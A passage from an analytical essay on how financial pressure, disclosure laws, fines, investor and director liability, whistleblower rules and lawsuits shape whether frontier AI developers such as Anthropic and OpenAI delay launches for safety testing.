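| 10% of revenue lost, costs unchanged | $15.26 billion | $0.77 billion | 1.2% |
| 10% lost, $0.5 billion of computing saved | $15.26 billion | $1.27 billion | 0.8% |
| 20% lost, costs unchanged | $13.56 billion | −$0.93 billion | 2.3% |

The shorter delay would have cut profit by 69% but used only 1.2% of the available funds. At the early margin of 11%, profit would have fallen from $1.85 billion to $0.17 billion, so a company with thin margins would lose a larger share of its profit from the same delay.

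Assuming that costs stay fixed probably overstates the loss. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on computing power under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and it could presumably have bought less. The third row assumes that it saved a tenth. But the example also assumes that no customer left for good, which understates the loss.

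In the same quarter, Anthropic recorded a charge of nearly $2 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity, which is more than the shorter delay would have cost. Investors can easily ignore that charge because adjusted profit excludes it. They can't ignore a delay as easily, because the lost revenue doesn't appear in the accounts as an item to exclude.

### Planning for the delay

Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should model how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, obligations to customers, earnings guidance and pay. A board that has already seen these figures may be less alarmed if the safety team later asks for more time.

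Anthropic once made a promise of this kind. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" in training, or a long delay before release. The May 2025 version provided for exercises in pausing training and for telling staff that pauses might happen. The July 2026 version puts an officer in charge of allocating enough resources to carry out the policy, but doesn't promise to budget for a pause. The company may still budget for one privately, and it has the cash. No other leading developer is known to have made a similar promise.

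For Anthropic, a delay budget would therefore matter more for investors' expectations than for cash. Suppose one quarter in four includes a delay that costs $1.7 billion. If the company's forecast ignores delays, it misses by $1.7 billion when one happens. Including the average loss of about $0.4 billion a quarter in the forecast would only reduce that miss to $1.3 billion. Waiting to announce a launch date until the tests are finished would probably relieve more of the pressure, but customers would find it harder to plan.

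Companies can also change the incentives by making product teams depend on safety work. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) recommended that companies delay model training and product releases when they miss a safety deadline. A product manager who wants to launch in November then has a reason to help the safety team hire people in June. Amodei said that Anthropic's security and testing teams had indeed had to hire much faster. But this works only if staff believe that the company will stop, and Anthropic made that less credible when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Its current policy relies more on public safety goals, which Anthropic promises to grade itself against but does not treat as hard commitments.

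### Records of overruled warnings

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company write a record before it acts on any important decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that names the person who overruled a warning but not the person who gave it.

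The timing matters because an objection recorded after a launch can no longer change it. Anthropic has become less strict on this point. Under its May 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to send the board and the trust their decision and staff feedback before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards. Under the July 2026 policy, they send these papers "promptly" after they approve a risk report. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each launch, so the trustees could learn about some objections when the model is already on sale. At OpenAI, the safety advisory group makes its recommendation before Altman decides, which should leave a record if he rejects it. Neither company has promised to publish warnings its leaders overrule.

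Companies may also be reluctant to keep such records because people who sue them can often demand internal documents. A lawyer might advise managers to discuss a worrying test result by phone. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that a good record also defends a reasonable decision that turned out badly. That is true for careful managers, but careless ones still have a strong reason to write nothing down.

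### Staff who report problems

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one person who can receive reports must be an executive who doesn't work under the officer in charge of the policy. The company promises to protect these staff from retaliation, to update the board on the reports every quarter, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns also forbids retaliation, but such a policy does little to settle a dispute when the company says it dismissed someone for another reason, as it did with three researchers in October.

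California has turned part of this protection into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids developers to punish employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if those employees report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. This covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The act doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who takes a concern to one may have much weaker protection.

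Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also protected employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against stockholders. An Anthropic employee who believes the company misled investors about its safety tests may have gained this protection when the company listed. OpenAI employees probably won't have it until their company's IPO.

### Executive pay

Some companies pay executives partly for safety. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, Boeing made safety and quality count for 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft business. The closest example among AI companies is Microsoft, which announced the same year that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in cybersecurity. No leading AI developer is publicly known to reward executives for holding back a model.

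A safety bonus would hardly influence the people at the top of Anthropic. The co-founders own so much stock that a 1% fall in the share price costs each of them more than $200 million. A bonus could matter much more to a product manager whose pay currently depends on launching in a particular quarter.

A manager whose bonus depends on having few incidents has a reason to underreport them, as employers might with workplace injuries. Basing the bonus on completed tests, or on an outside evaluator's assessment of them, would avoid some of this problem.

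Investors may soon find it harder to check such arrangements. The SEC has proposed reducing what companies must disclose about executive pay and limiting the number of senior officers whose earnings they must report in detail, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.

### What the disclosure laws make binding

A safety framework was once only a voluntary promise. Three laws now give such promises some legal force:

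| | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Due in January 2027 |
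| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models and reduce serious risks | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its own framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. A developer that has promised six weeks of tests can't legally skip them while the promise stands, but it can shorten the promise to two weeks and explain why. This makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly and leaves public criticism as the check on doing so openly.

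A developer's best-known safety policy may also not be the legally binding one. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI also has two frameworks, and either company could break a promise in one of its frameworks without necessarily breaching the other.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

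European law makes it harder for developers to escape safety obligations by rewriting their policies, because the AI Act itself requires them to reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the act, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost the company far more than a fine.

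There has been little enforcement to judge these laws by. New York has not started enforcing its law, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers for only four months. In California, the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework, so a vague promise can still help a company after the law makes it binding.

### Fines compared with the gain from launching early

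In the earlier example, launching on time instead of half a quarter late was worth $1.7 billion in revenue. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's maximum for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes of revenue. A company that compared only these amounts would launch on time and risk the fine.

The European maximum is much larger, but it is based on the previous year's revenue, which is a weakness when a company grows as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If every quarter that year had matched it, the maximum of 3% of annual revenue would have been $166 million, about a tenth of the gain from launching on time. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, which was $33.2 billion in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matched the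 third, the maximum would be about $1.5 billion.

That is close to the gain, but a company also has to consider whether the regulator would catch it. With a 20% chance of the maximum fine, the expected penalty is only $300 million. Fines this size could still deter a company that cares about its reputation or fears losing access to the European market, but they would do little to deter one that doesn't expect to be caught.

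### Investors who sue

Investors can claim much larger sums if a company misleads them about safety. People who bought shares in Anthropic's offering can sue over an important falsehood in its registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They paid $81.3 billion in total, so if the shares fell 5% below the offering price because a claim about safety tests proved false, they could seek about $4 billion, before any defenses Anthropic might raise. For most statements a company makes after listing, investors have to prove that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

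Regulators can also act. Boeing paid the SEC $200 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Courts usually treat general statements, such as a company's claim that it is committed to safety, as too vague for an investor to rely on. Falsely stating that a model passed a particular test is much riskier. Liability therefore encourages companies to be accurate about specific facts and to disclose warnings they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" reach the point at which its policy considers AI to have dramatically accelerated AI research. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that the company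 is considering whether to require people to approve some research tasks that its models now do automatically. That would slow work central to its business plan.

But these lawsuits compensate people who lost money on shares. Someone harmed by the model gets nothing from them, and if the share price doesn't fall, investors have little to claim.

### The duty to watch for critical risks

Directors of a Delaware company must try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring the company's most important risks, and must not ignore serious warnings from that system. Stockholders who sue over this duty usually lose because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

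Shareholder lawsuits against directors sometimes succeed when the danger is central to the business. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Two years later a Delaware court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

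An AI developer's board would find it hard to argue that model safety is a minor matter. The duty of oversight gives directors a reason to have a safety committee, ask for regular reports and keep minutes, which would help a safety team be heard. It does not require them to delay a launch, so a board that listens carefully to a warning and launches anyway has probably met it.

California's SB 53 may make the duty more demanding. Directors of Delaware companies may not knowingly let the company break the law, even for profit. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, a director who knowingly approved a launch that breached the framework could no longer defend the approval as a business decision. No known court decision has applied this reasoning to an AI developer.

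### People harmed by AI products

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company had rushed the release of GPT-4o and cut short its safety tests. OpenAI denied responsibility. Such lawsuits can make rushed testing expensive, because the plaintiffs' lawyers can request internal emails about launch dates and question the managers who set those dates.

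An earlier case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss his mother's lawsuit and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, without publishing the terms.

Meta's settlement of up to $17.1 billion with the state attorneys general shows that such claims can far exceed the fines for breaching a disclosure law. But they take years, and they work best when a victim can trace the harm to one product. If hackers used several companies' models to attack a hospital, its patients would struggle to prove which model had made the attack possible. A catastrophe could also cause more damage than any company could pay for, and a developer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond those that would bankrupt it.

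### Stockholder proposals and the SEC

Stockholders can also press a company without suing it. A federal rule, Rule 14a-8, often requires companies to put a qualifying stockholder's proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore one even if stockholders approve it.

Several shareholder proposals have asked companies for reports on AI. One on the ethical use of AI got about 37.5% of the vote at Apple in February 2024, and a similar one got about 43% at Netflix that June. A proposal for a report on AI and misinformation got about 21% at Microsoft in December 2023. Versions of it got less than 20% at Meta and Alphabet in 2024, but the founders of those companies have extra votes, so the results are a poor guide to what other investors wanted. Support above 40% is high enough to worry a board, although these investors were asking for information,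 not slower launches.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority, has strayed from its original purpose and has held back the development of state law. State law and each company's own documents would determine which proposals the company has to include. The SEC would also give managers more freedom to cast the votes stockholders entrust to them against proposals left off the ballot, though stockholders could opt out.

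This would remove an easy way to embarrass a board into explaining its decisions. The loss would be greater at Microsoft or Apple than at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote all outside investors.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A developer that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. Anthropic has warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). A company that worries about this may publish less.

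Anthropic's loosening of its policy is weak evidence for this objection, because the company gave other reasons for the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the February 2026 rewrite as the policy's most significant update so far. The person who led the rewrite wrote in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but that people had easily got the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". The same person thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

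Anthropic originally committed to testing its models at least every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had led teams to run frequent tests instead of more thorough ones. A safety deadline can evidently cause the same kind of short-termism as a quarterly report, so a company that relaxes a promise isn't always becoming less careful.

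Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to stay silent by deciding what companies must promise. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate, so staying silent breaks the law. It also excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But it lets developers decide how strict their safeguards should be, and a cautious lawyer will still prefer "may consider a delay" to "will delay for six weeks".
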